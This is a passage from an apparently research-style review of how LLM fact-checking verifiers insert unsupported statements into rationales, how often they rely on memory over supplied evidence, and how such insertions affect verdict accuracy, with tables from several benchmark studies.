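Exam-style logic questions have their own four error categories, including "overreaching claim", a conclusion stronger than the premises allow. An inference that goes too far therefore counts as a grounding error in one half of the benchmark and a reasoning error in the other.

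The bridge errors would probably receive these labels:

| Error | Kim, Lee and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Pham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | Intrinsic entity error | Unsupported premise, reused | Contradiction |
| Sydney remark | Extrinsic entity error, arguably also irrelevant | Unsupported premise, not reused | Groundedness violation |
| Remembered city | Extrinsic entity error | Unsupported premise, reused | Groundedness violation |
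| "1932 is before 1930" | Incoherent reasoning | Invalid inference | No clear category |
| Verdict contradicts rationale | Incoherent reasoning | Inconsistency | None, as the labels apply to steps |

### How often verifiers insert things

The largest count of errors in fact-checking explanations covers Chinese news and rumours and comes from *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which had eleven models each judge 2,000 claims and explain their decisions. The models apparently worked from memory, while the annotators had evidence from fact-checking sites. Two annotators labelled each explanation and a third settled disagreements, with agreement of 0.76 by Fleiss's kappa.

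They found flaws in 4,891 of the 22,000 explanations, or 22%. The most common flaw was fabrication, with 1,703 cases (7.7% of all explanations), followed by statements that conflict with known facts, with 1,340 (6.1%). There were also 716 cases of overgeneralized reasoning, 362 contradictions of the user's input, and 314 internal contradictions. In one fabrication, a model confirmed a rumour that a butcher in Jilin had killed 12 people, citing a police report and the local government. The police had found that no such case occurred.

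The prompts contained no evidence, so the annotators could only check whether a statement was invented or wrong. These rates therefore don't measure unsupported insertion in the sense used here, which also covers true facts that a verifier recalls from memory when it has been given evidence. The models are also old, and newer ones may fabricate less.

*GRACE* measures whether reasoning is supported by the supplied text. In its human-labelled test set of 437 reasoning traces, 44% and 49% of steps were unfaithful on the two sets of Wikipedia questions. Groundedness violations made up 46% of those errors, or about a fifth of all steps. But Pham and colleagues chose traces on which automatic judges disagreed, so ordinary rates are probably lower. The task is also question answering, and a verifier checking a short claim may be less likely to stray from the supplied text.

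*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) defines "hallucinated justification" as confident reasoning that the document supplied to the verifier doesn't support. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small verifier and sorted its errors by type, but they don't report a rate for this type. On scientific claims, 41.4% of errors came from demanding too much explicit evidence and 32.8% from mishandling negation or time. If each error has only one type, hallucinated justification accounts for at most the remaining 26%. The same calculation gives at most 9% for mathematical claims.

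Even those ceilings apply only to wrong verdicts. An error analysis that starts from wrong verdicts excludes rationales like the one with the Sydney remark, so it can't measure how often a verifier inserts unsupported or irrelevant statements.

### When memory replaces the evidence

The remembered city is the hardest case to catch because it may contain nothing false. Some developers address it in the prompt. The checker in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has models write encyclopedia articles, may answer "supported" only if the evidence states the claim or the claim follows directly from it. If the evidence doesn't mention the subject, the checker must answer "insufficient", never "refuted". The prompt includes three worked examples because judges otherwise tend to treat a missing fact as a refuted one.

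Law is a good place to test the opposite mistake, in which a model accepts a claim that the evidence doesn't establish, because a lawyer who cites a decision needs that decision to support the point, whatever the law is in general. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) builds a benchmark called PARCEL from 85 decisions of the New York State Court of Appeals from 2024 and 2025. A language model wrote short claims in the style of the explanations that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that…".

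The model wrote 849 supported claims and then altered them. To make refuted claims, it swapped names, reversed outcomes, changed conditions or attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge. For "not found" claims, it added a precedent that the decision doesn't cite, an argument that the court didn't discuss, or a plausible missing detail. The result was 3,396 claims, half of them refuted and a quarter in each of the other classes. Seven models received each claim with the full decision:

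| Model | Accuracy | "Not found" claims marked supported | Refuted claims marked supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 8.3% | 2.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 12.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 48.8% | 4.4% |

Overall, the seven models accepted 15.4% of "not found" claims and 4.3% of refuted ones. Llama accounts for much of that gap, but without it the figures are still about 9.9% and 4.3%. Invented precedents were the hardest to spot, with an average accuracy of 72%. Gemini 3 Flash's lead calls for some caution because Demir and Canbaz used that model to collect their example claims from real briefs, and it appears to have written the test claims too.

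Demir and Canbaz then read the 27 claims that at least six models got wrong. One claim says an appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision never uses those words, but it mentions a violation of Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a), which is that offence. Demir and Canbaz conclude that the models relied on remembered law over the text they were given.

That is a plausible explanation, but the benchmark scores verdicts and not rationales, so it doesn't directly show what the models relied on. The paper also doesn't count how many errors have this cause. The label is debatable too, because a lawyer might reasonably say that the section number identifies the offence, much as the FEVER annotators assumed readers know that Hawaii isn't part of Fiji. If the evidence had included the statute, it would have supported the same claim. An evaluator who wants to count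 this as a hallucination has to tell both the annotators and the models not to use legal background knowledge.

Removing evidence gives a more direct test of reliance on memory. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, asked verifiers for a verdict and the sentences behind it. They deleted those sentences, asked again, and repeated this for four rounds. A verifier that relies on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". On supported and refuted claims from FEVER, the verifiers kept these shares of their initial accuracy:

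| Verifier | Initial accuracy | Kept after one deletion | Kept after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |

A verifier can legitimately keep some of its accuracy after one deletion, because another sentence may also settle the claim or the verifier may have cited the wrong one. These explanations are weaker after four deletions, yet GPT-4o-mini and Llama still gave many of their original verdicts. Deng and colleagues conclude that current models rely more on memory than on the evidence. That seems too strong for Gemini and Qwen, which kept almost none of their accuracy. But a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that a verifier abstained, since it could have switched from "supported" to "refuted".

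Ordinary fine-tuning on claims with their evidence raised Llama's accuracy to 96%, but the tuned model kept 89% of that accuracy after the first deletion. When the training also included examples with the evidence removed, labeled "not enough information", accuracy was again 96%, but the model kept only 1% of it after the same deletion. Accuracy alone would not have distinguished the two verifiers. The deletion test doesn't count insertions, but it can reveal reliance on memory even in a verifier that writes no rationale.

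### Should irrelevance count as hallucination?

Researchers disagree about whether to treat irrelevant statements as hallucination or unfaithfulness. Kim, Lee and colleagues count irrelevant evidence against an explanation's faithfulness, and Zhao and colleagues include "irrelevant" among their types of hallucination. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which concerns questions about scholarly papers, lists superfluous content separately from hallucination and misinterpretation. The *CANDY* scheme has no category for an irrelevant statement within an explanation. The closest category covers output that departs from the instructions, particularly output unrelated to fact-checking, and it contains only five of the 4,891 flawed explanations.

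Irrelevant statements are worth counting mainly because they can lead the reasoning to a wrong conclusion. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) defines an irrelevant premise partly as one that may divert the model from the right solution. Irrelevant details can also make a weak rationale look thorough.

But neither point makes an irrelevant statement a hallucination. If the claim is that the bridge is in Sydney, "It opened in 1932" is irrelevant, but it comes word for word from the evidence, so the verifier didn't make it up. A hallucination rate that included such statements would rise whenever a verifier quoted more of its evidence, which is often what a careful reader wants.

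It therefore seems better to use "hallucination" only for unsupported statements and to give irrelevant ones a separate label. The Sydney remark, which is both unsupported and irrelevant, would then get both labels. Evaluators who prefer the broad definition can still add the two groups together, as long as they count statements with both labels only once.

### Labelling a rationale

The closest precedent for labelling along both lines is REVEAL, a dataset in which Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, labelled each reasoning step for relevance, support from evidence and logical correctness. A version for verifiers could work like this:

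1. Split the rationale into single statements, and delete any that the splitter added.
2. Mark where each statement comes from: the *claim*, the *evidence*, an *inference* from them, or none of these, in which case it is *inserted*. If a statement is offered as a conclusion but doesn't follow, mark it as an invalid inference.
3. For each inserted statement, note whether the evidence contradicts it or leaves it open.
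4. Mark whether each statement gives any reason to accept or reject the claim, alone or together with others.
5. Decide which verdict the rationale leads to, and compare that with the verdict given and the one required.

Applied to the bridge, steps 2 to 4 give:

| Case | Statement | Origin | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year | It opened in 1923 | Inserted, contradicted | Yes |
| Wrong year | It opened before 1930 | Inferred from the insertion | Yes |
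| Sydney remark | It opened in 1932 | Evidence | Yes |
| Sydney remark | That is not before 1930 | Inferred | Yes |
| Sydney remark | It is in Sydney | Inserted, left open | No |
| Remembered city | It is the Sydney Harbour Bridge | Inserted, left open | Yes |
| Remembered city | It is in Sydney | Inferred from the insertion | Yes |

If the rationale in the remembered city case were just "The bridge is in Sydney", an annotator could pass it as "from the claim" because those words appear there, but a claim can't be evidence for itself. The mark should apply only where the rationale reports what somebody claimed. If the rationale asserts the same thing as a fact, the evidence has to support it. This applies to the 12 victims in the Jilin explanation, since the number came from the rumour.

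**Common knowledge.** Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which the document puts the boiling point of water at 212°F and the claim puts it at 100°C. A verifier must know how to convert temperatures to match these, and neither text gives the conversion. Counting it as an insertion would penalize a step that the correct verdict requires. A guide could allow arithmetic, unit conversions and the meanings of ordinary words, and treat facts about particular people, places and events as insertions. Specialist knowledge, like the content of a statute, needs its own rule.

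**Corrections.** The rationale in that example first equates 100°C with 100°F and then gives the right figure. In such cases, *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) labels the sentence and then marks whether it is accepted, corrected or rejected in the reasoning as a whole. This method is worth copying because long reasoning often contains ideas that are later dropped.

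The annotation rules of *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) count a false claim again in every step that repeats it. A rationale that mentions 1923 in four steps would have four errors. This helps find every step that needs repair but makes wordy verifiers look less reliable. For a hallucination rate, it is better to count each distinct insertion once and record repeats separately.

Providers may show only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. Annotators can label what they see, but they should mark the rest as unknown, as Yu and colleagues do, because the full reasoning may contain insertions even if the summary has none.

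A language model can do some of this labelling if people check its labels. In the legal-reasoning study, the automatic labeller often confused misinterpretations with irrelevant premises and hallucinations, so the researchers had it explain each label for human evaluators to review. Defining the error types in the prompt also helps. When Pham and colleagues removed the list of error types, the models became worse at detecting unfaithful steps. The F1 score, which balances missed errors against false alarms, fell from 77.5 to 68.8 for Gemma-4-31B and from 74.6 to 68.7 for Qwen3.5-27B.

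Human labels also need checking. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), two annotators read each rationale and answered whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point in it was debatable. After an extra round of checking, the researchers revised 65 annotations across 106 cases. The question about debatable points is worth adding to any annotation guide because it separates rationales that are clearly wrong from those careful readers would disagree about.

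## How unsupported statements change the verdict

Verifiers produce both clean and flawed rationales for right verdicts, and for wrong ones too. Verdict accuracy counts right verdicts fully even when the reasons for them are bad, so it doesn't measure how often a verifier was right by luck or from memory.

### Right answers from false premises

*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* gives an example from a set of law exam questions. Under the rule supplied with the question, a person's domicile is the last state where they lived with no definite plan to leave. Marla moves from Montana to Colorado for a two-year course and may well stay on. Her domicile is Colorado because her plans are open-ended. Mistral-7B also chose Colorado, but it reasoned incorrectly that intending to stay for the length of the course could be enough. Another person, Acari, is an actor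 from Hawaii who takes a one-year job in California and plans to leave afterwards. Acari's domicile is still Hawaii, but the same reasoning would make it California.

Annotators labelled the reasoning of four older models on 30 such questions each. Their published counts cover 118 of the 120 answers. Leaving out three in which the model picked the right option but garbled its text, the counts are:

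| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No false premise | 36 | 11 |
| At least one false premise | 9 | 59 |

Of the 45 right answers, nine (20%) came from false premises. In the 11 wrong answers with no false premise, the model had left out something the argument needed.

A "false premise" here is usually a misreading of the law or the facts, not an insertion. Across 537 reasoning steps, the annotators marked 115 such misreadings, eight irrelevant premises and eight factual hallucinations. In one of the hallucinations, the model described a dispute between a company and a man called Pollux as a dispute between two companies. The error had no bearing on the question, which was whether the claim arose under federal law, and the model answered correctly.

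The study also used GPT-4o to label the reasoning on all 175 questions. By these labels, GPT-4-turbo answered 72.5% of the questions correctly but only 41.7% with flawless reasoning, so over two fifths of its right answers had a flaw. That share is probably far too high. The human annotators found a false premise behind only one of GPT-4-turbo's 17 right answers (other figures in the paper imply three of 18), and GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 13% of GPT-4-turbo's sound steps. At 4.6 steps per answer, nearly half of all flawless answers would get at least one false flag if the mistakes are independent.

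Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) tested newer models in *Beyond Verdicts*, examining only the reasoning behind correct verdicts. They gave 84 false health claims, each misrepresenting a real study, to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B. They split every explanation into separate arguments, and accepted an argument if it matched the expert reviewer's or if it was grounded in the study, relevant to the claim and sufficient for the verdict. Depending on the model, they rejected 13% to 20% of the arguments. Between 6% and 9% of all arguments contained something the study didn't support. Most of the other rejected arguments were too weak to justify the verdict, and very few were irrelevant.

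The grounding figures depend heavily on one person's judgment. One of the three authors rechecked everything that an automatic test had marked as ungrounded, knowing which model had written it. The recheck raised Qwen's grounded share from 50% to 81%.

The same experiment shows that a correct verdict may depend little on the evidence. GPT-5 called the claims incorrect 85% of the time when given no evidence, and 75% of the time when given the full study and detailed instructions. The higher figure may be due to memory or to a general tendency to reject health claims. Every claim in the set was false, so a program that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%.

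### Estimating the effect by association

The easiest way to estimate what insertions cost is to compare verdicts that come with one and verdicts that don't. Suppose a verifier checks 200 claims, with these results:

| Rationale | Claims | Right verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an insertion | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| Contains none | 140 | 119 | 85% |
| All | 200 | 155 | 77.5% |

If insertions caused the whole 25-point gap, removing them would raise accuracy on the 60 claims to 85%. The verifier would get 51 of them right instead of 36, and overall accuracy would rise by 15 claims in 200, or 7.5 points. In general, if a share $q$ of rationales contain an insertion, and accuracy is $a_1$ with one and $a_0$ without, the gain is

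$$\Delta = q\,(a_0 - a_1)$$

which here is 0.30 × 25 points. With so few claims, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 11 to 39 points, so the gain could be anywhere from 3 to 12 points even if the causal assumption holds.

It may well not hold, because the difficulty of a claim could cause both the insertions and the errors. When evidence is thin, the verifier may fill the gap from memory, and the claim is also harder to judge. Suppose the verifier gets every easy claim right and half of the hard ones, whether or not it inserts anything. If 48 of the 60 claims with an insertion are hard, it gets 12 + 24 = 36 of the 60 right. If 42 of the other 140 are hard, it gets 98 + 21 = 119 of those right. These numbers match the table, but in this example removing every insertion would not improve accuracy.

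The same claims seem to be difficult for many models. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same evidence for each of 215 claims whose reference label was "supported" or "refuted", at least seven models abstained on 26 claims, and none abstained on 76. An evaluator could therefore group claims by how often other verifiers get them wrong, then compare rationales with and without insertions within each group. This removes some of the bias, but claims in the same group can still differ in ways that affect the comparison.

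A wrong verdict can also cause an unsupported statement, because a model that has already reached that verdict may have to invent something to justify it. Removing the invention would then leave the verdict wrong.

Labelling can inflate the gap too. In the legal table above, answers were right 77% of the time without a false premise and 13% of the time with one. The formula would attribute a loss of about 37 points of accuracy to false premises. But the annotators could see the expert's answer, and someone who knows an answer is wrong has a reason to keep looking for the faulty step. It is safer to hide the verdict and the reference label from whoever labels the rationale.

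### Forcing a bad justification

An intervention avoids the problem of hard claims because the researcher keeps the claim the same, changes the rationale, and observes the verdict. This is unusually easy with a masked diffusion model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills them in any order. Each choice can depend on the text before and after it, so a researcher can fix any part of the output and have the model fill in the rest.

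Devasier (2026) did this in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* with LLaDA-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, on the 500-claim development set of AVeriTeC. The model received the evidence and judged each claim supported or refuted. Without intervention, it got 86.2% right when the verdict came before the justification and 89.0% when the prompt asked for the justification first.

In one test, Devasier fixed the wrong verdict and let the model write the justification. Another model, Qwen3-30B, sorted the results:

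| What the model wrote | Share |
|---|---|
| A justification that contradicted the forced verdict and supported the right one | 44% |
| A justification for the wrong verdict, with a logical error | 37% |
| A justification for the wrong verdict, with invented facts | 13% |
| Other failures | 6% |

Faulty reasoning was therefore almost three times as common as invented facts. In one example, the claim was that Jammu and Kashmir had been removed from the UN's list of unresolved disputes. According to the evidence, it was never on the Security Council's agenda, and the model treated this as proof that it had been removed. The model added no facts, but its conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence.

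Devasier then reversed the test by holding these justifications fixed and having the model fill in only the verdict. Accuracy fell to 57.3%, compared with 97.1% with the justifications that AVeriTeC's human annotators wrote.

In one case, the claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed as a Supreme Court justice on October 26, 2020. The evidence confirmed the appointment but gave no date. The justification included an invented one, that she "was confirmed on September 26, 2020". Given this justification, the model answered "refuted", but the reference label is "supported". The invented date decided the verdict because the date was the only detail on which the claim could fail.

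The 57.3% accuracy seems to include justifications that did not support the forced verdict. Devasier reports 17.2% accuracy on supported claims and 73.4% on refuted ones. According to Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, the development set has 122 supported claims, 305 refuted claims, and 73 with neither label. Weighting the two accuracies by 122 and 305 gives about 57.3%, which suggests that the test covered all 427 supported and refuted claims. If so, the justifications that did support the forced verdict lowered accuracy more than the average implies. Only about 24% of them led to the right verdict if all the other justifications did.

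Other features of the test exaggerate the damage. Devasier masked words such as "true", "supported" and "accurately" in the justifications so that the model couldn't read off the verdict. Justifications that refute a claim still contained revealing words like "hoax", but those that support one lost most of theirs. The model then tended to default to "refuted", which helps explain the 17.2%. The paper doesn't say whether the human justifications had the same words masked. Even with those words masked, they would come close to giving away the verdict, because Schlichtkrull and colleagues had annotators write them to explain how the evidence leads to it.

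The 40-point gap between 57.3% and 97.1% therefore compares sabotaged reasoning with nearly ideal reasoning. The drop of about 29 points from the model's ordinary 86.2% is a fairer measure of the harm. Invented facts alone can't be assumed to explain that drop, since they appeared in only 13% of the justifications and the paper doesn't report accuracy for those separately.

A further experiment made the model write more of its justification before it could fill in the verdict:

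| Share of the text written before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first quarter makes no difference because it is mostly formatting. After that, the model often had the right verdict early and dropped it as the justification grew. At 90%, it did about as well as always answering "refuted", which would get 71% of the 427 claims right. Devasier attributes the decline to errors that build up in the justification. That explanation fits the other results, but the experiment didn't count those errors, and forcing a model to fill its blanks in an unusual order could lower accuracy by itself.

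When nothing delayed the verdict, LLaDA settled it within the first few steps, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. An insertion that appears later can't have caused the verdict. LLaDA's verdicts depend strongly on a justification that is already present, but in ordinary use the model mostly settles the verdict before the justification. This is a good reason not to interpret the association in the 200-claim example as a causal effect.

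These results come from single runs of one small diffusion model, which was given the evidence and had room for only about 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) of justification. Most language models write from left to right, so reasoning placed before the verdict can always influence it. The model had only two labels to choose from, so it couldn't abstain, which would have been sensible given the Barrett evidence. Nobody seems to have checked Qwen's sorting of the justifications against human labels, although Devasier based the categories on about 50 justifications he had read himself.

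### Wrong verdicts despite complete evidence

Removing every insertion would still leave many errors. Pavlíček and colleagues followed the evidence for 293 claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0, a later set of adversarial claims. They first used small collections built from the annotators' evidence, so it was easy to find. One search delivered the complete reference evidence to the judge, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and in 56 of those cases the judge had the complete evidence but the final verdict was wrong.

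The most common error was abstaining when the reference label was "supported" or "refuted". This happened on 34 claims, 33 of which had complete evidence. Of those 33, the judge itself abstained on 15. On the other 18, it gave a different verdict, which the system's validation rules changed to "not enough information".

Those rules exist to stop the system from asserting what it can't ground in a passage, which is the damage that an unsupported insertion would do. Three of them came into play:

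- *Matching passage*: a supported or refuted verdict needs at least one passage that the judge has marked, with enough confidence, as pointing the same way.
- *Declared conflict*: the verdict "conflicting evidence" needs passages on both sides, and passages on both sides need that verdict.
- *Attribution review*: if the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks that the evidence establishes who said what and when.

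Over all 293 claims, they overturned 24 verdicts:

| Rule | Overturned | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching passage | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Declared conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution review | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The rules changed twice as many verdicts from right to wrong as from wrong to right. On AVeriTeC's 100 claims, they cut accuracy from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% that a program would get by always answering "refuted". On the Wikipedia claims, they produced a net gain of one correct verdict.

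Most of the accuracy loss came from attribution review, and some of it from a crude trigger. The rule sent the claim "35% of revenue goes to states. (In Nigeria)" to review because it misclassified "states" as a reporting verb. A better trigger would avoid this error, so these figures don't show that validation must reduce accuracy.

The matching-passage rule often detected real faults but could only abstain when it did. In five cases, including the Labor Day claim, the judge's reasoning was correct but the verdict field contradicted it. Taking the verdict from the judge's passage labels instead would have been right in all five.

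The effect of such rules on the number of correct verdicts also depends on the judge. Among the ten models that read identical evidence, the net effect without attribution review ranged from four correct verdicts gained to 15 lost.

The judge's 15 abstentions show the problem with adding too little to the evidence. It didn't accept that a film described as science fiction is not a horror film, or that a story from a satirical site is false, and in one case it didn't divide two stated counts to get a percentage. (Claude suggested this reading of the cases, and no person has independently validated it.) AVeriTeC's annotators could use common sense to make such inferences. A verifier that never goes beyond the literal evidence will make few insertions but will miss verdicts that careful readers would reach.

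Pavlíček and colleagues didn't count insertions, so their study can't show how many of the overturned verdicts depended on an insertion. The AVeriTeC loss appeared under every search method they tried, but the totals are small, and running the same requests again changed 20 of the 293 verdicts. They had also used these claims while developing the system.

Leaving out evidence can be as harmful as adding to it. Xu describes a claim that face masks cause hypoxia, which the evidence refutes for healthy people but qualifies for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models was given both parts and answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, although the label was "conflicting evidence". The panel chose one side in 28 of 150 such cases (19%). Counting insertions would miss this kind of error, because every statement in the rationale may be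 supported.

### When an insertion matters

An unsupported statement matters if it concerns the fact that decides the claim, as Barrett's confirmation date and the wrong year for the bridge did. Calling Pollux a company did no harm, because the verdict would have been the same for a person.

An insertion also matters if, like the remembered city, it fills a gap that should have led the model to abstain. Models do give verdicts too readily in such cases. Xu's panel answered "supported" or "refuted" on six of the 35 AVeriTeC development claims labelled "not enough evidence". Demir and Canbaz, whose models showed the same weakness, warn that a high score on supported claims may partly reflect a tendency to accept every claim.

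The problem may get worse when a search returns material that is related but doesn't settle the claim. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced their small collections with all of Wikipedia, correct abstentions on the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information" fell from 49 to 14. Nearly all the errors were "supported" or "refuted" verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether those verdicts rested on insertions, and some may have had good evidence that the original annotators missed.

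A simple test for a single rationale is to delete the unsupported statement and anything that depends on it, then ask a person which verdict the rest supports. The verdict on the bridge is still supported after the Sydney remark is deleted, but deleting the invented year or the remembered city removes the basis for the verdict.

This shows what the written argument depends on, but the model may have chosen its verdict for other reasons, as LLaDA's early verdicts suggest. To test the model, an evaluator can give it the edited rationale and ask for the verdict again. Since any edit may change a few verdicts, the evaluator should also run a control that deletes a harmless sentence of similar length instead.

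The evaluator should count newly correct and newly incorrect verdicts separately, because they can offset each other in the accuracy score. Suppose that deleting the insertions from the 60 rationales in the worked example corrected 12 verdicts but made seven others wrong. Accuracy over the 200 claims would rise by only 2.5 points, although 19 verdicts had changed.

Some of those seven lost verdicts may not have deserved credit. If a verifier had recalled the true date of Barrett's confirmation, it would have answered "supported" and matched the reference label, even though the evidence gave no date. Deleting the date should lead it to abstain, which the benchmark would count as an error. To measure whether a verifier uses only the supplied evidence, an evaluator needs labels based on that evidence, which may differ from the dataset's labels.

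## Comparing the same model as writer and as checker

Choosing the model with the lowest hallucination rate as a verifier works only if writing without errors and spotting errors draw on the same ability. They seem to when the model works from memory, but much less when it is given the evidence.

### A poor writer that checked well

An early test of the question comes from Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*. They had four models complete sentences from the first two words of a FEVER claim, and write five-sentence paragraphs about subjects with Wikipedia pages. Three workers then checked each sentence against Wikipedia. These shares were factual:

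| Writer | Completed sentences | Sentences in paragraphs | Whole paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 (11 billion parameters) | 33% | 10% | 0% |
| LLaMA 30B | 76% | 29% | 4% |
| LLaMA 65B | 68% | 33% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 37% | 23% |

Guan and colleagues' headline result is that GPT-3.5 was factual less than 25% of the time. They scored whole paragraphs, and a single bad sentence was enough to fail one, so only five of 22 paragraphs counted as factual.

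They then tested FLAN-T5, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT as verifiers, giving them ten retrieved Wikipedia passages per claim. FLAN-T5, the worst writer, got 93.8% of FEVER claims right, ahead of ChatGPT (92.8%) and GPT-3.5 (91.7%). Its lead was clearer on the paragraph sentences, only 27% of which were factual. Of the sentences FLAN-T5 accepted, 76% were factual, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 39% for GPT-3.5, which accepted about two thirds of all the sentences.

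Only FLAN-T5 and GPT-3.5 were tested as both writer and checker, so the evidence for the reversal comes from two models, both now very old. FLAN-T5 was also worse at checking text written by the larger models. But the result shows that a model can check text well without being able to write it well.

The evidence made this possible. Guan and colleagues varied it and measured accuracy on FEVER:

| Evidence supplied | FLAN-T5 | ChatGPT |
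|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 82% |
| The annotators' evidence | 93% | 94% |
| Ten passages from a keyword search | 88% | 87% |
| Ten passages from a neural search | 94% | 93% |
| Ten random passages | 65% | 62% |
| One false sentence pointing to the wrong verdict | 9% | 24% |
| The false sentence and the annotators' evidence | 48% | 59% |

Without evidence, ChatGPT was clearly better, presumably because it remembered more. Random passages made both models worse than no passages at all.

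Guan and colleagues treat ChatGPT's higher score on false evidence as a strength. It is a strength if the verifier should judge claims against facts about the world. If the verifier should report what the supplied evidence supports, it should follow that evidence even when it is false, and FLAN-T5's score of 9% is close to ideal.

### Recognizing a fact and recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compare the two abilities without supplying any evidence. For them, generation means answering "What is the capital of France?" and verification means judging whether Paris is the capital of France. Generative utility, $U_G$, is the average probability of a right answer. Verification utility depends on $\alpha$, the share of candidate answers that are false:

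$$U_V = (1-\alpha)\,P(\text{accept}\mid\text{true}) + \alpha\,P(\text{reject}\mid\text{false})$$

This is ordinary accuracy. If 10% of candidates are false, accepting every one of them gives 90% accuracy, and a verifier has to beat 90% to be more accurate than no verifier. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the best constant answer:

$$U'_V = U_V - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)$$

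To see how the two abilities develop, they invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models from four families on ten paraphrases of each fact. The models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

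Part of verification's early lead over generation comes from the scoring, since guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the open ones. But guessing can't explain why verification accuracy rose well above chance while generation accuracy was still near zero.

After training on paraphrases of a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked, but as verifiers they accepted both the new answer and the old one. Nothing in the training text indicated that the old answer was now false. The result is the most worrying one for fact-checking, because real updates often leave out that information too, and fact-checkers often encounter outdated claims.

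Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, apparently without web search. The false candidates were near misses, such as a closing price changed by up to 2%. The last column below follows from the two before it:

| Model | Right answers | True candidates accepted | False candidates rejected | Accuracy if 10% are false |
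|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | 47% |

None of the models reaches 90% on the corrected measure. If 10% of the candidates a user sees are false, believing everything would be right 90% of the time, so the user would do better to do that than to rely on any of the models, provided both kinds of error are equally bad. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 of them false, GPT-5.4 would catch 64 false ones and wrongly reject 162 true ones. Using it is still worthwhile if accepting a falsehood is more than about two and a half times as bad as rejecting a truth, which is plausible for a drug dose but less so for a basketball score.

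With equal numbers of true and false candidates, the six models rank in the same order for verification as for generation. The raw difference between the two scores is less informative, because it is largest for GPT-5.4 nano, which recalled nothing and verified no better than chance.

Checking can still settle questions that a model can't answer directly. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the score half the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If Alice proposes the right score and Bob a wrong one, the model accepts only Alice's in 0.80 × 0.88, or 70%, of disputes, and only Bob's in 2.4%. It accepts both in about 10% and neither in about 18%. (This assumes that the two verdicts are independent.)

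More reasoning didn't improve recall, and it made the GPT models more likely to accept candidates, whether true or false. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to medium, the share of true candidates that GPT-5.4 mini accepted rose from 71% to 91%, but the share of false ones it rejected fell from 54% to 43%.

Abstention also differed between the two roles. Several models declined to answer some of the open questions, but none declined to verify a claim. The required true-or-false format may partly explain this. When *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offered "uncertain" as an option, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it for 93% of English texts about invented entities.

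### When writing predicts checking

Qiu and colleagues found that models that wrote more accurately from memory also tended to be better at locating errors from memory. They had 14 models locate errors planted in passages, then scored the accuracy of the same models' descriptions of Wikipedia subjects. In Chinese, the only language for which they report this comparison, the correlation between the two abilities was 0.83. They attribute this to both tasks relying on remembered facts.

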